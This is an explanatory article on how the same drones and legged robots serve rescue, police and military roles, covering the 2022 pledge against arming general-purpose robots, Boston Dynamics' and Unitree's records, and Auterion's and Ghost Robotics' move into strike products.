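# Robots that serve in rescue, policing and strike roles: shared software, role boundaries and safeguards

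## How one robot can serve in several roles

Rescue teams, police forces and armies all use small robots, most of them drones, to look into places that people cannot easily reach. In Norway, volunteers now fly drones in almost every search and rescue operation. The Red Cross there joined nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026), a feature on the technology site Tu.no. Soldiers in Ukraine fly some of the same commercial models. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in 2024 Ukrainian units used the Mavic, a camera drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, for short, low reconnaissance flights. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (Schleich,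 Quenzel and Behnke, 2025), from the University of Bonn, presents a rescue system that runs on a Mavic with no hardware changes.

A robot's role is the job it is doing at a given time, whether rescue, policing or strike (carrying out an attack). Military scouting is closely tied to strike, since scouts often find what others then attack. A drone can change roles within a day.

One robot can serve in several roles because engineers build it in layers, each relying on the one beneath. The bottom layer is the autopilot, the software that keeps a drone or vehicle stable and takes it along a route. The next is the perception and planning stack, the software that senses the robot's surroundings, works out where it is, recognises objects and chooses its movements. The top layer consists of the operator's screen and the payload, which is whatever the robot carries for the task. Drones are the easiest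 example, but much of this also applies to ground robots, which are uncrewed vehicles that move on wheels, tracks or legs. The widely used open-source autopilot PX4 has a single codebase for aircraft, rovers, boats and submarines.

### One search flight, layer by layer

Suppose a walker fails to come home from a wooded valley one October afternoon, and a volunteer team launches a quadcopter with a colour camera and a thermal camera. This example is hypothetical, but all the equipment and software in it exist, and the Bonn system includes most of them.

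When a gust tips a drone sideways, a program called the estimator works out the drone's tilt from motion sensor readings. A controller compares that estimate with the intended tilt and computes a correction, and a mixer turns the correction into a speed for each motor. In the PX4 autopilot software, the motion sensors typically deliver a thousand samples a second. This layer does the same job in a police search as in a military scouting flight, because nothing in it depends on the purpose of the flight. The word "armed" misleads newcomers because PX4's beginner guide, *Basic Concepts*, uses it for any drone whose motors have power, so a rescue drone arms before every take-off.

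Next the drone needs to know its position, which it gets over open ground from satellite navigation such as GPS. Deep in a ravine or inside a building, the signal fails, so the Bonn team tracks visual features from one camera frame to the next and combines their apparent motion with the drone's reported speed and heading. In their tests the drone stopped within 4.7 centimetres of its targets on average, though they measured this against the drone's own position estimate. A police team searching a warehouse has the same problem, and a military scouting flight has it almost everywhere because the enemy jams the satellite signal. CSIS describes a reconnaissance drone, Vector from Quantum Systems, that navigates optically for this reason and changes radio frequency when someone jams its link. The military flight therefore uses a similar technique, but it also needs a radio that can withstand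 jamming.

A drone flying below the treetops has to avoid branches. In the Bonn system, distance sensors detect obstacles, and the software bends the commanded path towards the nearest direction that leaves enough room. If there is no such direction, the drone stops. The sensors become unreliable closer than half a metre, so the team wrote a separate mode for flying through doorways. A computer on the ground combines images from several drones into one three-dimensional map. A map can also help robots navigate. *GLIDE* (2025), a design for drones that guide a rescue vehicle to victims, includes one because a robot that reacts only to what is close by can get stuck in a dead end. Off-the-shelf drones now come with sensors for detecting obstacles. Udinmwen (2026), in *DJI's latest drone combines thermal cameras, AI and advanced sensors*, describes the Matrice 5T, which uses lidar and radar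 to find power lines at night. Police officers using a drone indoors need all of these functions, while a scout flying high over open fields needs fewer of them.

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each part of an image that resembles something in its training data. The Bonn software looks for people about twenty times a second and turns the drone's camera to keep a detected person in the centre of the picture. Detection can also happen after the flight. When rescuers resumed the search for a climber lost on Monviso, in the Italian Alps, in July 2025, drone pilots took more than 2,600 photographs and software flagged dozens of anomalies in them, India TV (2026) reported. People reviewed the anomalies, one of which was a red object. The team then flew a drone back to check whether it was a helmet, as one rescuer recounts in NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year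 Found After AI Spots His Helmet*. It was a helmet, and it led them to the climber's body.

The roles begin to differ in what the robot must recognise. Rescuers will walk to any warm shape in the valley, but officers looking for a suspect must establish who the person is, which a person detector cannot do. The suspect is also hiding, whereas a lost walker wants to be found and may be wearing something bright. Military detectors must recognise different objects, and they face an opponent who tries to defeat them. CSIS reports that when a volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set out in 2022 to recognise Russian equipment in drone footage, it found no product that could do so and had to organise the labelling of a large military dataset. Its test images included tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The consequences of a false alarm also differ.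 A rescue team has to make a second flight, while police may stop a bystander and a strike can kill someone.

The underlying method stays the same, though, and the software makes the detector easy to replace. Many research robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that carries messages among a robot's programs. Each program, called a node, publishes to named channels, and any other node can subscribe to them. Developers can therefore replace a detection node with another that publishes in the same format, without changing flight control. In *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations*, Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) list as an advantage of their system that other developers can replace its perception model, rules and flight commands for other drone tasks.

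Our drone's route is a series of parallel lines, so that its cameras pass over every part of the valley. Engineers call this method coverage path planning, and it has become increasingly common in search and rescue, according to *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Algorithms for Unmanned Aerial and Ground Vehicles* (2025). In the Bonn system, the operator marks points on a map and a planner joins them into a path that avoids known obstacles. Police can use the same pattern to look for a missing child, but for a moving suspect they need a plan that changes as the suspect moves. A scout has to plan for people on the ground shooting at the drone, which rescue planners don't consider.

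The Bonn operator sees every drone's status, live video and the shared map on a screen, and can supervise several drones at once. Commands took 839 milliseconds on average to show a visible result, which is too long for steering by hand, so the operator moves a virtual marker and the drone follows it. A safety pilot must also clear each drone for autonomous flight and can take back control by moving the sticks. Pandey and colleagues keep a person involved because conditions at a disaster change too fast for a pre-programmed route. In their design, a rescuer points left or right and the drone goes that way. The software read the gestures correctly 80 percent of the time in tests on recorded video of real people, and the drone flew only in simulation.

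A police operator could use the Bonn screen as it is, but the force would have to decide who may watch the footage and how long to keep it. Military scouting is a larger change, because the pictures go to people who may fire on what they show, rather than to a rescue party as in the valley. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, puts enemy positions from drones and other sources on a digital map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet.

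Payloads can differ between roles. The search drone carries its two cameras and perhaps a blanket to drop, while a police drone might carry a loudspeaker. In Ukraine the payload often decides the role. Units there rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies through the drone's own camera. According to CSIS, the same basic model serves as a scout, a radio relay or a weapon, depending on what its crew fits to it. But the payload doesn't always show the role. The Vector drones carry cameras and no weapons, equipment that would be ordinary for a mountain rescue team, yet they are part of a strike when their crews use them to find targets for heavier attack drones.

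### Dual-use, repurposing and the limits between roles

Technology of this kind is usually called dual-use. The term was in use by 1982, when the US National Academies applied it in *Scientific Communication and National Security* to technologies with both military and nonmilitary applications, including industrial robotics. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) credits the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress, and dates it to the 1990s. OTA's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from December 1993, describes dual-use items as those "also having legitimate applications", because its analysts started from weapons and noted that the same equipment had peaceful uses.

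Arms-control and export-control specialists still use "dual-use" for technology with both civilian and military uses. The term also has a broader sense. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, describes a technology whose intended use is good, or at least not bad, but which also has a harmful use that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this definition for robotics, and it suits the present subject because it covers policing. If a police force used a drone designed for finding lost walkers to follow peaceful demonstrators, the narrow definition would not apply because no army is involved.

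Forge acknowledges that the broad sense of "dual-use" covers too much to control, because almost anything can be misused to do harm. He suggests asking how likely the harmful use is in a given time and place. For example, he considers scissors dual-use between airport security and baggage claim. By that test, a camera drone might be dual-use near a front line but not elsewhere.

Repurposing is narrower than either and means using a machine, program or model in a role its maker did not intend. The distinction is useful because roles can overlap in three ways, only some of which involve repurposing.

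People can modify a civilian product for military use. Righetti and Boulanin cite Ukrainian soldiers who adapted commercial drones, and Betaflight, open-source flight-control software that Ukrainian manufacturers now use widely in one-way attack drones. The original makers had no part in the decision and may not have known of it.

A supplier can also offer one product for every role, or a project can aim at several roles from the start. STEADFAST, a Dutch research programme on swarms of drones that work with human operators, includes both military and first-responder operations in its full title. Its developers planned for both, so using such a system in a flood or on a battlefield does not repurpose it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report from the project, warns that data, algorithms and categories also move between civil and military uses, so a label devised for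 one setting can affect decisions in the other.

An army can also lend a robot to rescuers. A scouting drone can look for people on rooftops after a flood without any alteration. The loan changes who gives the orders, and for how long. Forge calls this pattern, in which something with a harmful first purpose gains a good second one, "a kind of reverse dual use" and leaves it out of his definition of dual use. People under the drone still cannot tell which role it is in or who will receive the pictures.

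In each of these cases, someone may want to keep the robot in one role. A role boundary is any technical, contractual, organisational or legal limit meant to do that. Examples include software that blocks flight in a set area, a sales contract that forbids weapons, a police rule on who may authorise a flight, and a statute.

People who agree that boundaries between these roles matter disagree about who should enforce them. Some would leave it to manufacturers. In a 2022 open letter, six robot companies opposed arming general-purpose robots, meaning robots sold for many tasks. Others would rely on the user's chain of command, with its orders, training and legal duties. A third group wants designers and lawmakers to set limits before anyone buys or flies the machine. The three groups disagree about how much rescue and strike systems share when measured, how commercial drones became weapons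 in Ukraine, which safeguards still work after a robot is modified, whether police and military procedures keep the roles apart, and how using the same robots in combat affects rescue work.

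## The case for keeping general-purpose robots unarmed

The argument for letting makers enforce the boundary against arming general-purpose robots starts with who can buy the robots and where they can go. When an army mounts a gun on a vehicle, its officers answer for the weapon. A hobbyist can buy a robot online, arm it and send it up someone's stairs from several streets away, with no military orders or training to restrain him. The company that made the robot may be the only organisation able to stop him beforehand.

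Six robot companies made a version of this argument in October 2022, in an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". The news site Axios published the full text in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, led the group. The others were Agility Robotics, which makes two-legged warehouse robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian supplier of research vehicles; Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS; and Unitree, a Chinese company known for cheap four-legged robots. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that sells four-legged robots to armed forces, did not sign.

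The immediate cause of the open letter was a run of popular online videos in which people had strapped guns to commercial robots. Crowe (2022) noted in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that the signatories made some of these robots.

### What the six companies promised

The signatories worry about a combination of three properties. These robots work remotely or on their own, the public can buy them, and they can reach places where people live and work that earlier machines could not. Armies have flown armed drones by remote control for more than two decades, and private citizens in many countries can buy rifles, but an armed robot with all three properties would let a private person bring a gun into a building without going there.

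The companies also argue that armed robots would damage public trust, and with it the benefits they expect from unarmed ones. Rescue work depends on that trust, because someone pinned under a collapsed floor might not let a robot come close after seeing one carry a rifle on the news. Boston Dynamics, in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, lists search and rescue among Spot's existing uses, along with gas detection, inspecting unexploded munitions and checking buildings after fires.

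Robots can lose public acceptance even when they are unarmed. In 2021 the New York Police Department suspended its limited use of Spot after a backlash over the cost and possible surveillance, as Kelly (2025) recounts in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. The department later resumed the programme and bought two of the robots. Boston Dynamics was concerned enough about the robot's image to refuse a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house. An executive told the Associated Press, in a 2020 interview carried by NDTV, that this would have framed the robot negatively.

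Boston Dynamics also has a commercial reason to keep its robots unarmed. Most of its customers are industrial firms such as manufacturers and utilities, and an armed Spot on television would not help sales to them. That makes the company's promise more believable. The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to a company whose home government wants armed robots.

In the letter, the companies promise not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that makes them possible, and not to support anyone else who does. They also promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, but they do not commit to a particular feature or date.

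They concede that their own commitment is not enough, so they ask lawmakers to work with them to promote safe use and prohibit misuse. They also ask every organisation, developer, researcher and user in robotics to make a similar pledge not to build, authorise, support or enable weapon attachments. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the public needed to be able to trust robots, which required "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it".

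The signatories limit their pledge by saying they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so they do not object to armed military drones. It is less clear whether this exception covers an army that buys a commercial walking robot and adds a gun. On the natural reading, the pledge still applies, because the robot is one of the signatories' own products and the combination is new. But a company under pressure from its government could argue that the combination counts as "existing" technology, particularly as more armies field armed walking robots.

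In its published ethical principles, Boston Dynamics rules out partnering with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems. It accepts government work within those limits, and the company says it is committed to working with police departments and the military. Its customers include the Dutch defence ministry and Italy's national police. Under these principles, a soldier can use the company's Spot robot to inspect a suspected bomb.

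### How Boston Dynamics enforces its terms

Boston Dynamics begins enforcement before delivery by requiring public safety customers to set out exactly how they will use Spot before it ships one. Kelly reported in November 2025 that about 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide, at a starting price of around $100,000, and that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police tactical units) in the United States and Canada used them. That is few enough police buyers for a sales team to talk to each one.

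Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits buyers from using the robot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. If a buyer intentionally breaks this rule, the warranty is lost, the software licence ends automatically, and the contract's usual limits on damages no longer apply. The company may also disable some or all of the robot's functions. In the 2020 interview, the company said it can also refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, a slower remedy after which the robot eventually stops working.

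Customers who rent have even less freedom. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), Boston Dynamics still owns the robot and can inspect it on ten days' written notice. If the company has credible information that a customer intends to violate a material term, it can cancel the lease and take the robot back from wherever it is.

Both contracts also require police forces and other public safety users in the United States to adopt and publish a policy on their use of Spot before the first delivery. Boston Dynamics tells them the policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation. They must also take the company's basic training course. The policy requirement comes close to what Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly he wants, which is for police to specify in writing and in advance when they will use robots. But Boston Dynamics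 can change its contract whenever it likes, and a resident who thinks the police have ignored their policy is not a party to that contract.

Apart from the inspection of leased robots, nearly all of this depends on someone telling the company that a customer has broken the rules. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected more broadly, telling Kelly that people cannot rely on a particular company's goodwill. She compared robots with guns, where the rules on use apply whoever the manufacturer is. Her organisation wants state and ideally federal laws. The companies would probably agree with much of that, since they asked for legislation themselves, but they differ from her on how much the maker can achieve before legislators decide.

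The maker's control over its robots stopped a sale this year, though through worker backlash rather than the safeguards the company had designed. In May 2026, Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* reported that Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell Spot to a firm that supplies police departments. The robot could have released smoke, an aerosol mist or flash-bangs, which stun people with light and noise. A company spokesperson said the terms barred protest control and allowed use only against armed or barricaded suspects or in hostage situations.

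One former employee said the company's ethics committee had approved the sale because it thought the equipment could make such situations safer for police. When executives announced the deal, staff objected because they doubted that Boston Dynamics could control the circumstances in which police used the robot. One cited a raid, unrelated to the company, in which a flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib and critically injured him. Several employees spoke against the sale at a company-wide meeting, and the company withdrew from it shortly afterwards. The spokesperson said the sale had risked undermining the pledge against weaponisation.

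Boston Dynamics kept its promise, under a fairly strict interpretation of what a weapon is. But its formal review had reached the opposite conclusion, and the contract language about weapons had not settled the matter. The outcome changed because employees felt able to argue with their managers. Police forces that want such equipment can still turn to other suppliers. Kelly reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that can do similar tasks and deploys smoke bombs.

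### Pledges by open-source developers

A company that sells robots can refuse a customer, but developers who publish free code can't, because they may never know who is using it. Open Robotics signed the letter but acknowledged in its own post, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, that the permissive licences on ROS and its other projects make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people building weapons with them. It promised instead to withhold its own labour and expertise.

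ArduPilot had taken a similar position almost five years earlier. It is an open-source autopilot that, like PX4, runs on aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. Its licence lets anyone use and change the software for any purpose, including a military one, but its developers accept restrictions on their own work. In the code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted on 2 January of that year, members of the development team pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use the software. The code of conduct prohibits deliberately changing ArduPilot to support weapons and knowingly designing, testing or using armed systems that run it. Developers must also try to understand the purpose of a piece of work when there is reason to think the vehicle may become a weapon.

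Most codes of this kind cover only behaviour inside a project, but ArduPilot's weapons rule also applies to its developers' paid work and personal projects. The maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the contributor, temporarily or permanently, but they cannot penalise someone who downloads the code and has no contact with them.

The project has since extended the rule to AI systems that write code. ArduPilot's guidelines for AI coding assistants prohibit them from generating code that supports weaponisation or helping with contributions that violate the developers' code of conduct. The person who submits the work must disclose the assistant's part in it and take full responsibility. These limits matter because an assistant can now do programming for which a weapons maker would once have needed an experienced developer. But the guidelines are a text file in the project's repository,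 aimed at contributors, and somebody adapting a private copy can delete the file before starting.

ArduPilot's developers know they have little control over how people use their software. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on the project's forum, a member of the development team regretted that people use it as a weapon in numerous conflicts. He said the team had voted not to get involved, and that beyond this it could only decline to support or advertise armed systems. He added that the project fully supports search and rescue equipment, which can be very close to an armed version. Another participant said he had always cringed a little at the software's functions for dropping bags of flour or fruit, since dropping supplies and dropping a bomb pose the same aiming problem, and that he had become choosier about whom he helped.

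Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 used drones that ran ArduPilot, and the developers' pledge could not have prevented it. The pledge is still useful because it keeps weapons features out of the official version, which every user receives, and denies arms makers the advice of the people who know the code best. An army with its own engineers can do without that advice, but a lone hobbyist may not be able to, and the open letter was written with hobbyists in mind.

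### DJI's withdrawal from Russia and Ukraine

DJI, which makes the Mavic, did not sign the letter. But several months earlier it had stopped selling in two countries at war, which was further than the signatories later promised to go.

Pressure on DJI began in March 2022, when Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote to its chief executive. He alleged that Russian forces were using the company's products to guide missiles and kill civilians, and he asked DJI to block drones bought or activated outside Ukraine. DJI called the allegation "complete nonsense" (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*) but offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine through geofencing, software that warns about or blocks flying in set areas. A spokeswoman conceded that users could evade the geofencing fairly easily. On 25 March MediaMarkt,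 Europe's largest electronics retailer, took DJI products off its shelves.

In April, DJI said it did not aim its advertising or sales at military users and "unequivocally opposed" anyone fitting weapons to its drones, in a statement quoted by Packet Storm. On 26 April it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. A spokeswoman said DJI wanted to make a statement about its principles, not about any country, but she also mentioned export control laws and possible legal consequences, as Bateman reported in *Drone maker DJI halts sales in Russia and Ukraine citing anti-war stance*. Legal risk and a damaged reputation in Europe also gave DJI reasons to suspend sales, so the episode cannot show how it would have acted on principle alone.

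It does show how little a national sales ban can do about a product that fits in a suitcase. Volunteers from Finland had already delivered 140 DJI drones to the Ukrainian military in early March, and people elsewhere in Europe could still buy them in shops. Ukrainian units were still flying Mavics in 2024, two years into the suspension. The ban also did not distinguish between roles, so it applied to a Ukrainian fire brigade as much as to a Russian artillery unit.

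### Unitree's record since 2022

Unitree has been the most severe test of the letter among its signatories, and the problems with its robots began before it signed. In late July 2022 the company tweeted that it opposed any modification that could harm people (Vumetric, *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests*, 2022). In August a robot closely resembling its Go1 model appeared at a Moscow arms fair with a rocket launcher on its back. Chen Li, a co-founder, said that Unitree did not support military applications (South China Morning Post, *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*). The company blamed resellers and said it could not trace the robot's source. Two months later it signed the letter, which promised to review customers' plans carefully, when possible.

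In May 2024, more than 2,000 Chinese and Cambodian soldiers took part in an exercise called Golden Dragon. *Robot dog highlighted at China-Cambodia joint military exercise* (2024), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back firing and leading an infantry team. The NZ Herald reported that Unitree's name was visible on the robot. A soldier told state television that the robot could find the enemy and then strike.

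A Unitree manager, identified only as Mr Huang, said afterwards that the company had known nothing about it. "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it," he told Sky News in *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* (2024). He added that Unitree was thinking about how to prohibit military use. His remarks imply that the company still had no working way to enforce its position, almost two years after it signed a promise to review customers and explore technical safeguards.

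Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and security risks, described a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a robot carrying a rifle hits a target and a close-up shows the Go2 logo. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing published pictures of a training exercise with two Unitree robots, one armed with a rifle and the other with a rocket launcher. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a paper from Shiv Nadar University, reports that Chinese ground forces have also fielded modified Go2 robots since 2024 in the command responsible for the border with India.

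The evidence for 2026 is less direct. China's defence ministry confirmed that the Chinese and Mongolian armies trained together in Inner Mongolia from 30 May to 6 June in an exercise called Steppe Partner 2026, which included uncrewed reconnaissance and strike drills. The ministry's account, published by Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) as *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力*, names no manufacturer. Press reports such as TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* linked an armed machine in the drills to a wheeled model that Unitree unveiled some weeks later. That link is plausible given the earlier footage, but it is weaker evidence than a logo on camera.

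In August 2025 Unitree stated that it had always been a civilian robotics company and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. The claim about modifications is believable. Nobody has published evidence that Unitree itself fitted a weapon, and the Chinese army is not the only military to have armed the company's robots without its help. Kharon notes that US Marines fitted one with a rocket launcher for a test in 2023.

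Kharon reviewed procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five of them are on American or Canadian export control lists. Many of these sales may be innocent, because engineering departments everywhere buy cheap robots for teaching. Tongji University, which spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March 2025 and has bid for army contracts, said they were for research and student training. But North University of China, which has a long history in weapons research, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Any serious review of customers' intended applications should have flagged that purchase.

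In a May 2025 letter, the US House Select Committee on the CCP named the same university and Beihang University, and also cited sales to Chinese police for surveillance. The committee's members wanted action against Unitree and were not neutral readers of the evidence. Later that year, Unitree told The Wire China that it does no business with military-affiliated parties. That statement fits the procurement records only if Unitree does not count universities with defence licences as military-affiliated, or if resellers made the sales without its knowledge.

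Unitree differs from Boston Dynamics in its legal constraints and its ties to the state. Austin Wang, who studies emerging technology at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 barred the company from disclosing what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Its silence is therefore hard to interpret. Emergency public funding "brought it back to life" in 2017, according to a government document cited by Kharon, and the city of Hangzhou subsidises the company heavily. The makers' case assumes that a maker can refuse a customer, and it is doubtful that Unitree could refuse the Chinese army.

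The other is price. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) gives the Go2's starting price as $1,600. Unitree sells its robots on Amazon and through distributors, so it could not interview each buyer even if it wanted to. Its prices also weaken Boston Dynamics' safeguards, because customers who cannot afford a Spot can buy a Unitree robot without signing the Spot contract. The police department in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for its first Unitree robot in 2025. A spokesman told The Wire China that other companies had a better product but the department could not afford it.

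In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission responded to Chinese robots by barring new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The signatories had instead asked lawmakers to prohibit owners from misusing any robot, wherever it was made.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the remaining signatories have complied. The six companies set up no auditor, penalty or list of customers they had turned away. The public learned about Boston Dynamics' flash-bang deal from former employees who spoke to a reporter, and about Unitree's difficulties because soldiers let cameras film its logo. Agility Robotics, ANYbotics and Clearpath Robotics sell largely to warehouses, industrial sites and laboratories, where a breach would attract much less attention. A lack of reported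 breaches would therefore be weak evidence that they had refused anybody.

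## The case for one platform in every lawful role

Ghost Robotics did not sign the open letter against arming general-purpose robots, though it says it applauds the letter's spirit. In *Robots in the Real World*, a statement on its website, the company complains that the signatories never defined "general purpose", and it cites the videos of armed Unitree robots as a reason to doubt the pledge. Its main objection is that policy on such robots is so important that, in a democracy, the elected government should set it, not individual companies.

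Supporters treat the machine as neutral. "The robot is a tool, right?" Gavin Kenneally, Ghost's chief executive, told The Washington Times (2022). A truck can carry blankets or shells, and nobody expects its manufacturer to approve each load. The officer who chooses the load must follow rules of engagement, answers to superiors and possibly a court, and knows far more about the situation than the manufacturer does.

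To supporters of one platform for every lawful role, Boston Dynamics' cancelled flash-bang sale looks troubling because unelected employees decided what police tactical teams could buy and overrode the company's own ethics committee.

The argument is stronger in wartime. When DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, it treated the invader and the defender alike. An invader has had time to stock up, while the defender may depend on whatever it can buy quickly. If civilian firms make the best small drones and refuse all military customers, they hurt the defender more.

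Rescuers may also benefit from sharing a platform with the military. A mountain rescue team might buy two drones and keep them for years, so a company that sells only to such teams has few sales to cover its development costs. An army that orders tens of thousands of drones spreads those costs over many more units. It also pays engineers to solve problems that rescuers share, such as navigating without a satellite signal. Ghost lists the internet, jet air travel and GPS as civilian benefits of American military funding.

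Four-legged robots are a more recent and more awkward example. Martina reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped to fund. Their low price came from China's manufacturing industry, and the Chinese army now has the robots too.

### Auterion, from search and rescue to strike drones

Auterion has followed this reasoning further than most companies. Its founder, Lorenz Meier, created the PX4 autopilot, and the company began by supplying open-source drone software for commercial and civilian use. In October 2021 it demonstrated live drone video to American police and fire departments at a conference in Perry, Georgia. Romeo Durscher, its head of public safety, said that a drone arriving first could show whether a pan or a whole house was burning, so that the fire service could send the right crews (Auterion, 2021). A sheriff's deputy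 from Alameda County, California, praised the technology for letting officers identify threats from a safe distance.

Auterion was already selling to users in several roles at once. DroneDJ described one release of Auterion's operating system and mission control software as offering more autonomy and data to police, first responders and rescue operators. Auterion promoted the same release to users flying intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance missions.

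In June 2024 Auterion introduced Skynode S, a small combined computer and flight controller "for kinetic military use", meaning use in attacks. It uses computer vision to guide a drone to a ground target when jamming cuts off its pilot and GPS. Auterion (2024) said Ukrainian forces had already used it successfully at the front.

Auterion also called the product dual-use in its announcement, because civilian operators could use it to fly small, cheap drones indoors or in restricted airspace. That is true in the narrow sense, but Auterion described the strike use first and the civilian use near the end, so the product is closer to Forge's "reverse dual use".

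All the performance figures come from the company. Auterion stated that Skynode S raised success rates from 20 percent to over 90 percent, without explaining what counted as a success or how many flights it had compared. The version of the announcement on its website, dated a day later, omits both numbers and limits the claim of immunity to jamming to the last phase of the approach (Auterion, 2024). The website version is safer to rely on.

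Auterion justified the product by citing its ethics code, which it summarised as a commitment not to withhold its technology from liberal democracies. The *Code of ethics* is worded slightly differently. In it, the company promises not to withhold technology from "democratic institutions that protect the freedoms we enjoy", and to work only with governments that are democratically elected and have a free press. It also rules out technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

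Unlike the open letter, which commits its signatories to refusing certain work, Auterion's code commits the company to supplying certain customers. It gives a rescue service and an army in the same democracy an equal claim to be supplied. The code leaves open who judges whether a country's press is still free, and what happens to equipment already delivered if it isn't. Auterion also promises in the code to contribute its improvements to open-source projects, where governments it refuses to work with can download them. This matters less for its strike software, which is proprietary.

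In July 2025 Auterion won a $50 million Pentagon contract to send 33,000 Skynode strike kits to Ukraine, as McNabb (2025) reported in *Auterion Wins $50M Pentagon Contract to Deliver 33,000 AI‑Driven Drone Strike Kits*. Meier told the Financial Times that the company would deliver them by the end of the year and that the contract was ten times larger than the previous one, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. The kits can detect and track a moving target up to a kilometre away, though nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that figure either.

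The contract works out to about $1,500 per kit, roughly what Auterion promised in 2024, when it compared the price to a smartphone's. This price is the best evidence for the claim that military orders produce cheap equipment, because a volunteer rescue team could afford it. But the only customers Auterion's announcement mentions flying Skynode S are Ukrainian, and it mentions no rescue team.

Auterion has since moved further into weapons. In September 2026 it and a Ukrainian partner, Airlogix, began building more than 5,000 long-range attack drones for Ukraine near Munich. The longer-range model can fly up to 1,500 kilometres. The German government placed the order, which industry sources put at about 300 million euros. The German news agency dpa called Auterion an arms company in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026).

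In November 2026 Auterion also agreed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, to plan a high-volume factory in Germany (Singsit, 2026, *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*). The factory would start with SkyFall's Shrike, an FPV strike drone. Meier said the two companies had already supplied Ukrainian units with more than 50,000 drones that had target detection and final-approach guidance (InternetUA, 2026, *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині*).

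Each drone from the new factory would run AuterionOS, the operating system Auterion also offers to rescuers. Its *Public Safety* page still advertises a search and rescue package, with thermal cameras and software that identifies objects on the ground, under the slogan "one platform, one architecture".

A search team that buys this package probably gets better-tested software than a small civilian company could write, but it also becomes a minor customer. Auterion says it built its military products in response to customers' needs and requests, and a buyer of 33,000 units can expect more attention than a county fire department that wants a better map of a flooded street.

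Improvements can also pass from rescue software to strike software. Auterion's terms of service let it train its AI on aggregated, de-identified customer data. If that applies to all its customers, a volunteer flying a drone to look for a lost walker may help improve software for strike drones. Someone should tell the volunteer, who might not object, particularly in a country that feels threatened by Russia.

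### Ghost Robotics' rules on who may buy

Ghost Robotics grew out of research at the University of Pennsylvania, where the US Air Force, Navy and Army had funded much of its two founders' doctoral work. Jiren Parikh, who joined them as chief executive, suggested focusing on a market like the military because it needed robots and had the budget for them, according to Digital Trends.

Parikh later told TechCrunch that Ghost would sell only to the United States and allied governments, but would not dictate how they used the robots. "Because we're selling to the military, we don't know what they do with them," he said. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, asks public safety customers to explain their plans before it delivers a robot.

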